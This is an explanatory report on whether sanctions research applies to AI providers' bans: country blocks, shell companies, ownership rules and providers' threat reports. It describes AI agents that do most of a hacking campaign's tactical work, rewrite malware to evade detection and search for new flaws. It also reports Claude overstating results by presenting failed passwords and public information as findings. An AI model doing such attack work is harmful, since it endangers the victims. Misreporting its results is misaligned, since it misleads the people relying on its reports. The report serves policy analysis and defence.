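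Drezner suggests that targeted sanctions may work only by making powerful people unhappy, so that they press the government to give way. If the government can protect or compensate them, the sanctions fail. An embargo may also work by causing public unrest or the fall of the government.

This comparison has limits. The UN combined its broadest sanctions in the 1990s with military force in Iraq, Haiti and the former Yugoslavia, so it is hard to tell how much the sanctions' breadth mattered. Drezner called his own conclusions preliminary and asked for more rigorous statistical work. He also mainly measured concessions, the aim at which targeted sanctions do worst in the Consortium's data.

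His finding is therefore a poor argument for country blocks on AI. Comprehensive sanctions put pressure on a government by making its whole population poorer. A provider that refuses to serve China isn't trying to make Chinese students and programmers demand a change of policy. If blocking them helps at all, it helps by also blocking malicious users whom the provider couldn't identify individually.

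Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that sanctions on an entire country work better than sanctions on one region of it, because companies find regional rules complicated to apply. This argument for broader sanctions does apply to AI. Providers have a similar difficulty in Ukraine, where they must separate users in occupied areas from everyone else.

### What listing does to its targets

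The Consortium and Hufbauer's team scored sanctions episodes, so their success rates don't show how much revenue or research a listed company lost. Benn Steil and Robert Litan, whose work Drezner also reviews, looked more closely at the targets of US attempts to change policy in Sudan, Russia and China by restricting access to American capital markets. All the targeted organisations found other finance at minimal cost.

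US financial measures against terrorist groups worked better. A Treasury warning was enough to make foreign banks stop dealing with the groups, because the banks feared losing their own access to the American financial system. The companies in Steil and Litan's study could borrow elsewhere, but few international banks would take a terrorist group's business. In both cases the result depended largely on how other suppliers responded.

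A target's own government can also reduce the harm from sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that authoritarian governments can distribute the losses so that supporters gain and opponents pay. A sanctioned company that its government considers important may therefore suffer less than a similar company without that support. If a foreign AI laboratory loses access to an American model, its government could similarly provide money, computing power or access to domestic models.

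### Removing a capability

Denying someone a model resembles a strategic embargo, in which a government withholds particular critical goods from an adversary "to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities". The adversary doesn't have to agree to anything, so its pride and political commitments matter much less. Pape deliberately left strategic embargoes out of his study. He was pessimistic about using sanctions to persuade, which does not show that strategic embargoes fail.

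Sanctions on Iraq did not bring about the quick coup that policymakers had expected, and Hussein kept obstructing weapons inspectors, but Drezner considers the sanctions "quite effective" at denying him weapons of mass destruction. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to deny a capability. However, it took an embargo on the whole country, UN inspectors worked on the ground, and the forbidden materials had to cross a border. Using an AI model over the internet involves no shipment that an inspector could seize.

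Arms embargoes also target a capability, and the evidence on them conflicts. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) considers them the prime example of the sanctions most likely to succeed in civil wars. The Consortium's 2012 report places them among the least effective UN sanctions unless the UN adds measures against individuals or commodities. The findings differ partly because researchers define success differently. The political scientist Michael Brzoska, whom Drezner cites, found that embargoes had become better at stopping weapons deliveries but changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time. The effect on deliveries matters more to a provider than the effect on behaviour.

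An arms embargo also favours whichever side already has the most weapons. Similarly, a ban on access to AI models does little to a user who has already downloaded a capable open-weight model or collected a large set of a model's answers to train another model on, but it may stop a newcomer.

Coercion can sometimes work in AI too. A company that depends on Claude for its products may change its behaviour if the provider offers to restore its account in return. This is unlikely to work on a fraud ring or an intelligence agency, which can try again under another name.

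### Why an account is easier to replace

The owner of a frozen bank account cannot reach the money in it and may struggle to open another, because other banks check new customers against the same sanctions lists and risk severe penalties if they ignore them. Losing a model account is usually much less serious. The owner may lose some saved work and prepaid credit, but a new account may need little more than an email address, a phone number and a means of payment. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies suggest how easy it can be to open accounts in bulk.

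A provider can also ban an account with little effort. A government that stops trade loses its own companies business, and the Security Council has to negotiate each new set of sanctions. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in six months. A single account ban may constrain someone far less than an asset freeze, but the provider can ban them again whenever it recognises them. There is little sanctions research on contests in which one side can impose thousands of small penalties and the other can replace what it loses within hours.

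Evasion occurs in both fields. Biersteker stresses that as soon as sanctions are imposed, people can profit by evading them, often by setting up a second company.

Of the factors that affect whether sanctions work, the availability of substitutes probably applies most directly to AI models. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade with the country imposing them exceeded 10% of the target's GDP, compared with a third of the time overall. They also note that embargoes have more impact when the target can't replace the goods. Similarly, a ban should hinder a hacker who needs the best model more than a propagandist who can use almost any model.

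### Timing, goals and other suppliers

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in the first year, while at least 60% of the failures lasted more than three years. In figures published by Cato Unbound, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. The usual explanation is that targets adapt by finding new suppliers and building up domestic industries. But governments lift sanctions that have worked and often keep those that haven't, so successful sanctions would tend to be shorter even if targets never adapted.

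Adaptation is nonetheless a problem for restrictions on AI access, and it probably happens faster than under other sanctions. A country under sanctions may need years to move workers and investment into new industries, whereas a software developer can often switch models in days. Denying a frontier model is therefore likely to be most valuable just after its release, before competitors match it.

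Sanctions also work better when the target doesn't expect them and can't stockpile. But governments often get more from threatening sanctions than from imposing them, because a target may give way to avoid them. Providers face the same choice. A warning makes sense for a customer who might comply, but it gives someone distilling the model time to collect more answers. OpenAI gave developers about two weeks' notice before its July 2024 block, which was considerate to legitimate customers but also gave everyone else time to find another way to get access.

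Clear goals seem to help. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) examined 30 years of data and found that sanctions on countries were effective only when the goal was well measured. Sabatini and Isard (2025) advise governments to state a limited objective publicly from the start. An AI provider could, for instance, announce that it aims to keep a banned group away from a new model for three months. It could then check whether it met that goal by seeing how soon the group returned, which it couldn't do with a goal like "protecting national security".

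Sabatini and Isard also urge governments to coordinate with allies, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk explain that targets have fewer ways around sanctions when more countries take part. Access to AI models depends on companies as well as countries. If OpenAI and Anthropic both refused a user, that user could still turn to a Chinese provider that welcomes foreign customers, or run an open-weight model on rented computers.

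## Can a ban on a company reach its shell companies?

A company that has lost access to a product can return to the same supplier through a shell company, which is legally registered but has little or no business of its own. According to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), anyone can set one up online within hours or days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The new company can then open a bank account, sign contracts and apply to an AI provider as a business customer.

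Most shell companies are legitimate. People use them, for instance, to hold shares or as neutral ground for a joint venture. Refusing them all would shut out legitimate customers, so a provider has to work out who owns or controls each one.

### How a banned company keeps trading

The simplest way around a ban is through a subsidiary. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 because Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their parents get American technology.

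A company's real owner is harder to identify when a nominee lends their name to it. In December 2009 Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. As Findley, Nielson and Sharman recount in *Global Shell Games*, investigators found that a New Zealand company called SP Trading had hired the plane. Its only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies for other people had been paying her $15 a time to sign documents, and she was the director of scores of companies. She knew nothing about the weapons. New Zealand law let the real owners stay anonymous, and investigators had still not identified them when the book came out.

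A banned company can also move its whole business into a new one. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gives an example in its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026). After the Treasury sanctioned a company for drug trafficking, the company reincorporated under another name, with new owners on paper, and continued as before.

Shell companies are common in serious financial crime. In a blog post about the book *Global Shell Games*, Sharman (2014) cites a review of 213 cases of high-level corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

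### Why a list of names ages

Until September 2025, the Commerce Department's Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not a subsidiary that was legally a separate company. To restrict such a subsidiary, Commerce had to find it and list it by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) raised the concern that listed companies could respond by creating more companies, which Commerce would then have to list as well.

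The bureau takes much longer to list a company than a company-formation agent takes to set one up. A committee from several departments first has to vote on the evidence, and the bureau has to publish a rule. Names can also stay on the list too long, because the committee can add one by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it.

The Treasury has similar delays. It sanctioned the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin in December 2022. Potanin had owned a Cypriot company, Sentimare, and transferred it to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his children. The Treasury didn't list Sentimare and the foundations until June 2024, although it had already stopped the foundations from moving money through American banks.

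Since 2024 Commerce has listed some addresses as well as names, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. An address can be a useful warning, but many unrelated companies may share it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that was the official address of 2,000 companies.

### How easy is it to buy an anonymous company?

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to identify a company's beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it. This depends on the agents who form companies for customers, because if an agent never checks who a customer is, the police may have no way to find out later.

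Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a field experiment to see whether agents were checking customers' identities. Their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to nearly 3,800 agents in 181 countries. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly varied other details. Some customers seemed to come from rich countries with little corruption, while others resembled corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists. Some offered to pay extra.

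About half of the replies didn't ask for certified photo identification, and about half of those didn't ask for any photo identification at all.

In 2020–21 the team repeated the experiment with over 5,400 approaches. The table gives Findley and colleagues' figures for the share of all approaches that led to each outcome, which don't add up to exactly 100%.

| What the agent did | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
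|---|---|---|
| Didn't reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for identification, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A customer would have needed to approach about 11 agents in the first round, and 10 in the second, to get one offer of an untraceable company. BYU News' *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds* gives a figure of fewer than four for the first round, which seems to count only agents who replied. Either way, someone could find a willing agent by sending emails for an afternoon.

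The change between the rounds is too small to prove that the problem got worse, especially as the researchers contacted different agents. But there was no sign of improvement in the second round, although governments had introduced stricter rules over the previous decade.

Untraceable companies were easiest to get in rich countries. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 agents in offshore financial centres to get one, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. American agents rarely answered, but of the 660 who did, 274 offered a company without requiring identification.

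Agents also paid little attention to how suspicious a customer seemed, though they were more careful about possible terrorists, and American agents were more careful when an email mentioned the US tax authority. Offering extra money made agents less likely to ask for the right documents. When the customer looked corrupt, fewer agents replied, and those who did were less likely to follow the rules. The researchers suspect that the more honest agents were the ones who didn't reply.

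A provider can't solve this by trusting companies from well-regulated countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with the official grades for those countries' laws. A country's grade for its beneficial ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour, and its grades for two related rules explained almost none.

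In the experiment, the researchers emailed agents but never bought a company, so some agents might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The results are also at least five years old. Still, they suggest that a certificate of incorporation, which a provider might accept as proof of a customer's identity, proves only that the company exists.

### Shell companies and smuggled chips

Recent American prosecutions involve people who used small companies to get around controls on AI hardware. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, as did Hsu's company, Hao Global. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company based in Sugar Land, Texas. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried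 to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

A month later, prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company called Janford Realtor as a front. Despite its name, Janford had never handled a property deal. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China and received more than $3.89 million from there. Investigators stopped two more shipments, which included ten supercomputers.

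A list of banned foreign companies would not have stopped anyone from selling to Janford. An ownership check would probably have failed too, because according to the indictment its owners were two people living in the United States, one of them an American citizen. The better clue was that Janford, an estate agency, wanted advanced AI chips. An AI provider can look for similar mismatches, such as a small travel agency that sends Claude millions of requests about training language models.

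### Three ownership rules

The Treasury, the Commerce Department and Anthropic have each written an ownership rule.

The Treasury's rule is called the **50 Percent Rule**. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company counts as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies.

Commerce copied this approach in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. Commerce chose the Treasury's threshold partly because exporters were already used to it, but asked the public whether to lower it.

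Anthropic's rule is based on where a customer's owners are headquartered, so it doesn't depend on a government list. It covers businesses whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, and Anthropic gives majority ownership as only an example of this.

| | Treasury | Commerce | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose shares count | Sanctioned people and companies | Parties on the Entity List, a military list and some sanctions lists | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions |
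| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50%, or other control through ownership |
| Effect on the company | Americans generally can't deal with it | Sellers need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology | It can't use Claude |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | In force |

Because using a model over the internet probably isn't an export, the Affiliates Rule matters mostly for chips and other things that someone sends abroad. Anthropic's rule covers use of the model itself, including by customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder.

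### A worked example

Suppose A and Z are Chinese companies on both the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List. They own shares in five companies outside China and the United States, and independent investors from supported countries own the rest. The table treats the Affiliates Rule as if it were in force.

| Company | Who owns it | Treasury and Commerce | Anthropic's majority test |
|---|---|---|---|
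| B | A owns 60% | Restricted | Restricted |
| C | B owns 50% | Restricted | Not restricted |
| D | A owns 30% and Z owns 25% | Restricted | Probably restricted |
| E | A has cut its stake from 60% to 49% | Not automatically restricted | Not restricted |
| F | A and a French company own 50% each | Restricted | Not restricted |

**Company C** shows how the government rules treat chains of ownership. A owns 60% of B, which owns half of C. Because A owns most of B, the Treasury and Commerce treat B as restricted. They then count B's full 50% stake in C, rather than the 30% that A holds indirectly, so C is restricted too. Kharon explains that the calculation starts again at each level. If C owned half of another company, that company would also be restricted, although A's indirect share of it would be just 15%.

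Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it calculates indirect ownership, but the method makes no difference to C, because neither 30% nor 50% is more than 50%.

**Company D** has no majority owner, but A and Z together hold 55%. The Treasury and Commerce add up such stakes. Anthropic refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural, which suggests it adds them up too.

When a company's owners face different restrictions, Commerce applies the strictest to the company. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, gives the example of a company owned 45% by a party on the military list and 10% by a party on the Entity List. The company would face the Entity List restrictions, which are broader.

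**Company E** escapes both percentage tests if A really has sold the shares. So would any company that E fully owns, even though A still has a 49% interest in it. It remains unclear who bought A's shares and whether A still makes the decisions.

**Company F** is a 50-50 joint venture. A ban on companies owned "50% or more" would cover it, but Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%" does not, so a Chinese company could choose an equal split to avoid the ban. Anthropic could still refuse F if it decided that A controls F through its shares. That would be hard to judge, because an equal partner can often block decisions but can't make them alone.

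### Control without ownership

Someone can control a company without owning half of it, by choosing its directors, lending it most of its money or having a relative hold the shares. In its 2014 guidance, the Treasury didn't automatically extend sanctions to such companies, but it advised Americans to be cautious about dealing with them because it might sanction them later. Commerce treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag", which means the exporter has to investigate further before selling.

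In March 2026 the Treasury went further, warning that a sanctioned person who gives up property only on paper still has an interest in it, so Americans can't deal with it. Warning signs include a sale to a relative, a price far from market value, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and a former owner who stays involved. If A had sold 11% of E to its chairman's brother for a token sum, the Treasury might treat the sale as a sham.

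The penalties can be large. In June 2025 the Treasury fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million. GVA had knowingly managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch through his nephew, and also failed to comply with a subpoena.

Davis Polk, a law firm that advises companies on sanctions, argues that the new guidance weakens a clear rule without explaining what will replace it. Many of the warning signs also have innocent explanations. Wealthy people often put assets in trust for their children, and an honest sale of a sanctioned person's shares is likely to fall close to the date of the sanctions. The firm adds that the Treasury penalised some people who had relied on legal advice based on its earlier guidance.

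With a fixed ownership percentage, an honest business knows which customers it can serve, but an evader also knows exactly how many shares to sell to get below the threshold. A control test is harder to evade, but two careful people could apply it to the same company and disagree. Anthropic's rule combines the two, which is easier for a company acting under its own contract than for a government that can impose fines.

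Another gap in the Affiliates Rule is that it applies only to foreign companies. It would not restrict sales inside the United States to an American company wholly owned by a listed Chinese one. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

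### False ownership records

A provider that wants to know who owns a customer can consult a public register, if the customer's country has one. Britain and the European Union promoted registers of beneficial owners during the 2010s. Owners legally had to declare themselves, but as of January 2022 they didn't have to provide any proof. Findley and colleagues found false names in Britain's register, including "Mr XXXXXX" and "Mr Jesus Christ", whose residence was listed as Heaven.

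Checking passports would remove these entries but wouldn't expose a nominee who used their real identity. Lu Zhang could have shown a genuine passport. To learn that she was a front, someone would have had to ask why a fast-food cook was running scores of companies.

Commerce tried to make exporters bear the risk of missing information. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company but can't find out how much, it has to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption that applies. This discourages customers with known links to a listed party from giving vague answers. It does less when a customer's owner is completely hidden, because the exporter has no reason to ask, though exporters could still be liable for a mistake they didn't know they were making.

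### What checking costs a provider

Software can check a customer's name against a list almost instantly, but tracing the customer's owners may require documents from several countries, and the owners can change soon afterwards. Commerce acknowledged that its rule would take exporters more time and money than checking names, particularly when a listed party was a private company that published little information. The government's searchable list would also no longer include every restricted foreign company. Exporters could buy ownership data from specialist firms, but would remain responsible for the result of their checks.

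Commerce expected the rule to add very little to its own paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that pausing the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. Most of the cost would therefore fall on companies checking customers they turned out to be allowed to supply.

An AI provider would face the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 100,000 business customers, that banned companies secretly control 100 of them, and that each ownership check costs $50. Checking every customer would cost $5 million. If the checks exposed half of the 100, the provider would have spent $100,000 per company caught. Checking only the 1,000 largest customers would cost $50,000, but a banned company could then divide its work among several small shell companies.

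Lost sales may cost more than the checks. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic executive put the effect of the company's rule on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company benefits from appearing willing to make sacrifices for security. Still, a loss of that size shows why a provider might prefer not to check its customers too closely, much like the formation agents who asked fewer questions when a customer offered more money.

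Ownership checks are probably most worthwhile for large, well-known groups. The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that Anthropic's rule could affect. Their main subsidiaries are fairly easy to identify, so Anthropic can stop them from buying Claude openly. They could still buy it through a nominee, but they would have to trust the nominee with their data, and Anthropic might cut off the account without warning. These risks matter much more to a company that wants to build a product on Claude than to one that needs a few weeks of access.

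### A rule traded away

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, the White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule, which began on 10 November.

The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

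When it introduced the rule, Commerce had concluded that listing subsidiaries one by one was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security. The government then went back to listing them individually in return for progress on trade. Commerce may still have been right about the risk, since a government may reasonably decide that a trade agreement is worth more. But the reversal makes the rule harder for exporters to plan around, and it has given listed companies 14 months to reduce their stakes below 50% or move shares to other owners.

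Commerce warns in its guidance that, even during the suspension, selling to a front or shell company acting for a listed party would probably break the law. But an exporter no longer has to refuse a subsidiary just because of who owns it, so the government would need evidence that the subsidiary was buying for its parent.

The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule and Anthropic's rule both stayed in force throughout. Anthropic can keep its rule or drop it at any time, regardless of what the US and China agree.

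## What do AI providers' own reports show about banning state-linked users?

Ownership checks help against companies that apply as business customers. But a state hacker or propagandist can open an ordinary personal account, so the provider has to recognise them by how they use the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish reports on such users. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, some linked to states and others to criminals.

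The reports are good evidence that providers can find state-linked users and learn a lot from them, but weak evidence that bans stop these users. A provider can't follow a user who switches to another model, and may not recognise one who comes back.

### How a provider finds and removes an operation

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse related to hacking. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and the work of its investigators.

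Other investigations begin with a tip. Meta gave OpenAI a lead on a user, probably in Russia, who was writing political articles for African news sites. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, pointed Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic. OpenAI found one fraud network, probably in Cambodia, by luck when the network texted a fake job offer to what looked like random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

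Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so those eight would have looked innocent on their own. But investigators can also group accounts wrongly. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations had connected through the same commercial VPN server, and such a server may also have many unrelated customers.

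The next step is attribution, the judgement that the accounts belong to a particular person, company or state. Investigators rely on several kinds of evidence:

- **Language and working hours.** The users who invited American officials to paid consultations claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong. But they wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters normally used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours.
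- **Matches with other investigations.** In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already tracked by two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity.
- **What users reveal about themselves.** Three Iranian propaganda teams hid their location from Anthropic, then repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude.

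Attribution is often uncertain. Anthropic has "high confidence" that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but only "low confidence" that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants in Syria.

Finally, the provider bans the accounts, adjusts its monitoring to recognise the same habits, and shares what it knows. It may send other companies and governments indicators such as web domains, internet addresses and social media accounts. Sharing this information can disrupt an operation more than the ban does. For example, when a Russian-speaking user was developing malware with ChatGPT, OpenAI got the website hosting the malware to remove it.

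### North Korean job fraud

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose users behaved like participants in a well-known North Korean scheme. Workers in the scheme get remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

The users fell into two groups. One group, the organisers, tried to automate writing CVs tailored to particular job advertisements and looked into how to track their applications. They also wrote messages to recruit people in the United States to receive company laptops, which someone elsewhere could then operate. The other group were probably contractors, some perhaps in Africa, who used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to ask the organisers about their pay.

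OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, so it linked them to North Korea based on how closely they resembled earlier cases. It also could not tell how many of them had been hired.

Banning the accounts probably achieved little, since many other models can write a CV. But OpenAI learned about each stage of the scheme from the accounts, and shared this information with other companies and the authorities. Sharing it may have been more valuable than the ban, because it could help them find the Americans who keep laptops at home for the scheme, and those people are harder to replace than ChatGPT accounts.

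### The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most serious case of 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computers. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

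The hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as which data to steal. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

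Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but the group had apparently already given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Closing a Claude account does not remove a hacker who is already inside a company's network, so the warnings may have mattered more than the bans, provided that the victims acted on them.

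### A smear campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI described a banned account whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister, after she criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

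About two weeks later, the same person asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that didn't seem to come from OpenAI's models.

The campaign failed, but probably not because of ChatGPT's refusal. None of the videos OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. According to the user's report, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

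Other progress reports described a much larger programme that the user called "cyber special operations". The user claimed 300 people worked on it in one province alone, and that they had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Their tactics included posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and spreading a fake obituary of another. OpenAI couldn't confirm the staffing, but it found traces of the obituary from August 2023.

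The ban did almost nothing to deny the operators a capability, because they had models on their own computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off. But it would have been hard to learn as much about the programme any other way.

### Political comments from China and Russia

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. The people behind the first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often linking to real news stories.

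Users in the second group wrote comments and commissioned cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments. OpenAI thought the users were probably supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests but couldn't identify which institution employed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic judge an operation's reach using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. OpenAI put the Chinese activity in Category One, and most of the posts got little or no response.

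The Russian operation behind the fake Burke Institute did slightly better, at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though its other posts had few views. The institute's website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and claimed famous academics such as Noam Chomsky among its experts. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models, so banning the operators took away a tool for advertising the institute but didn't stop them from running it.

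OpenAI isn't a neutral observer of the Chinese campaigns, because it depends on new data centres and because accounts connected to the second group had also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Its evidence that the accounts were fake may be sound, but many Americans have their own reasons to worry about electricity prices. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had changed anyone's mind.

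### Did the banned users come back?

The table shows what the two companies disclosed about how long each operation lasted and whether the people behind it returned.

| Case | How long it ran | Did they return? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean job fraud | Not stated, but OpenAI banned similar users in both February and June 2025 | Probably, after the February bans |
| Chinese hacking campaign | Start date not stated; bans over ten days in September 2025 | Not stated |
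| Campaign against Takaichi | User consulted ChatGPT in mid-October and late October 2025 | Not stated, but the campaign continued without ChatGPT |
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | Not stated; some linked X accounts date from late 2025 | Not stated |
| Burke Institute | Website registered in February 2025; bans announced in August 2026 | Not stated |

In four of the five cases, the provider didn't say whether the users returned. They may have given up, moved to another model, or opened new accounts that the provider hasn't noticed. The North Korean case is the clearest sign of a return. In the cases OpenAI reported in February 2025, the users manually prompted AI to invent job histories, and by June they were trying to automate the work.

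The evidence from some other operations is better. In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to STORM-2035, an influence operation probably linked to Iran. By June 2025 OpenAI had caught it again. The operation was writing posts in Spanish and English on subjects such as Scottish independence. It had earlier produced material for websites, Instagram and X, but this time OpenAI found its posts only on X, where they typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes.

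The operation was therefore smaller when it returned, but the ban may not have been the reason. Its operators may have been using other models elsewhere, and OpenAI thought they were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that a Philippine marketing company that promoted President Marcos had probably tried to return several times. In October 2025, OpenAI described the return of another influence operation, probably Russian.

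Banned users can switch to another provider. The Russian operation asked ChatGPT for video prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' models. The user who wrote articles for African news sites also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. A Chinese researcher designing software to target air defences had connected the software to a model on an internal network while also using Claude.

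Providers can cooperate when banned users return, and one company's ban can lead to another's. OpenAI noticed that banned users were returning to ChatGPT and tipped off Anthropic, which then found an account producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved.

### Many of them came from blocked countries

OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, yet it had to ban the users behind the data centre comments and the Burke Institute. Three Iranian state propaganda institutions were using Claude even though Anthropic blocks Iran. They were planning influence campaigns in several languages, and one drew up plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader.

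Blocking their country didn't keep these people out. But providers' reports can't show how many others the block discouraged, because someone who never opens an account can't be banned.

A country block can also make it easier to ban someone. In one case, an account in China was drafting specifications for a system to defend ships and submarines against torpedoes. Anthropic couldn't attribute the account to a specific organisation, but it could still ban the user, both for working on weapons and for using Claude from an unsupported region. Banning someone for their location requires evidence of where they are, which may be easier to get than evidence of who they work for.

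### Do the models give attackers new abilities?

In the early reports, providers usually found that AI made attackers somewhat more efficient. In a typical report from June 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to two Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, whose members used ChatGPT to edit scripts, fix configuration problems and research American military networks. It found no evidence that its models had given them "novel capabilities" that they couldn't have got from public sources.

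The 2026 reports no longer support such a reassuring conclusion about hacking. In September Anthropic described an espionage operation that it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to monitor whether security software could detect their malware. If it could, the agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Security companies have traditionally slowed hackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation makes that much less effective.

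The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

In another case, a group of Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates, had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents kept working while the group was away. One search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

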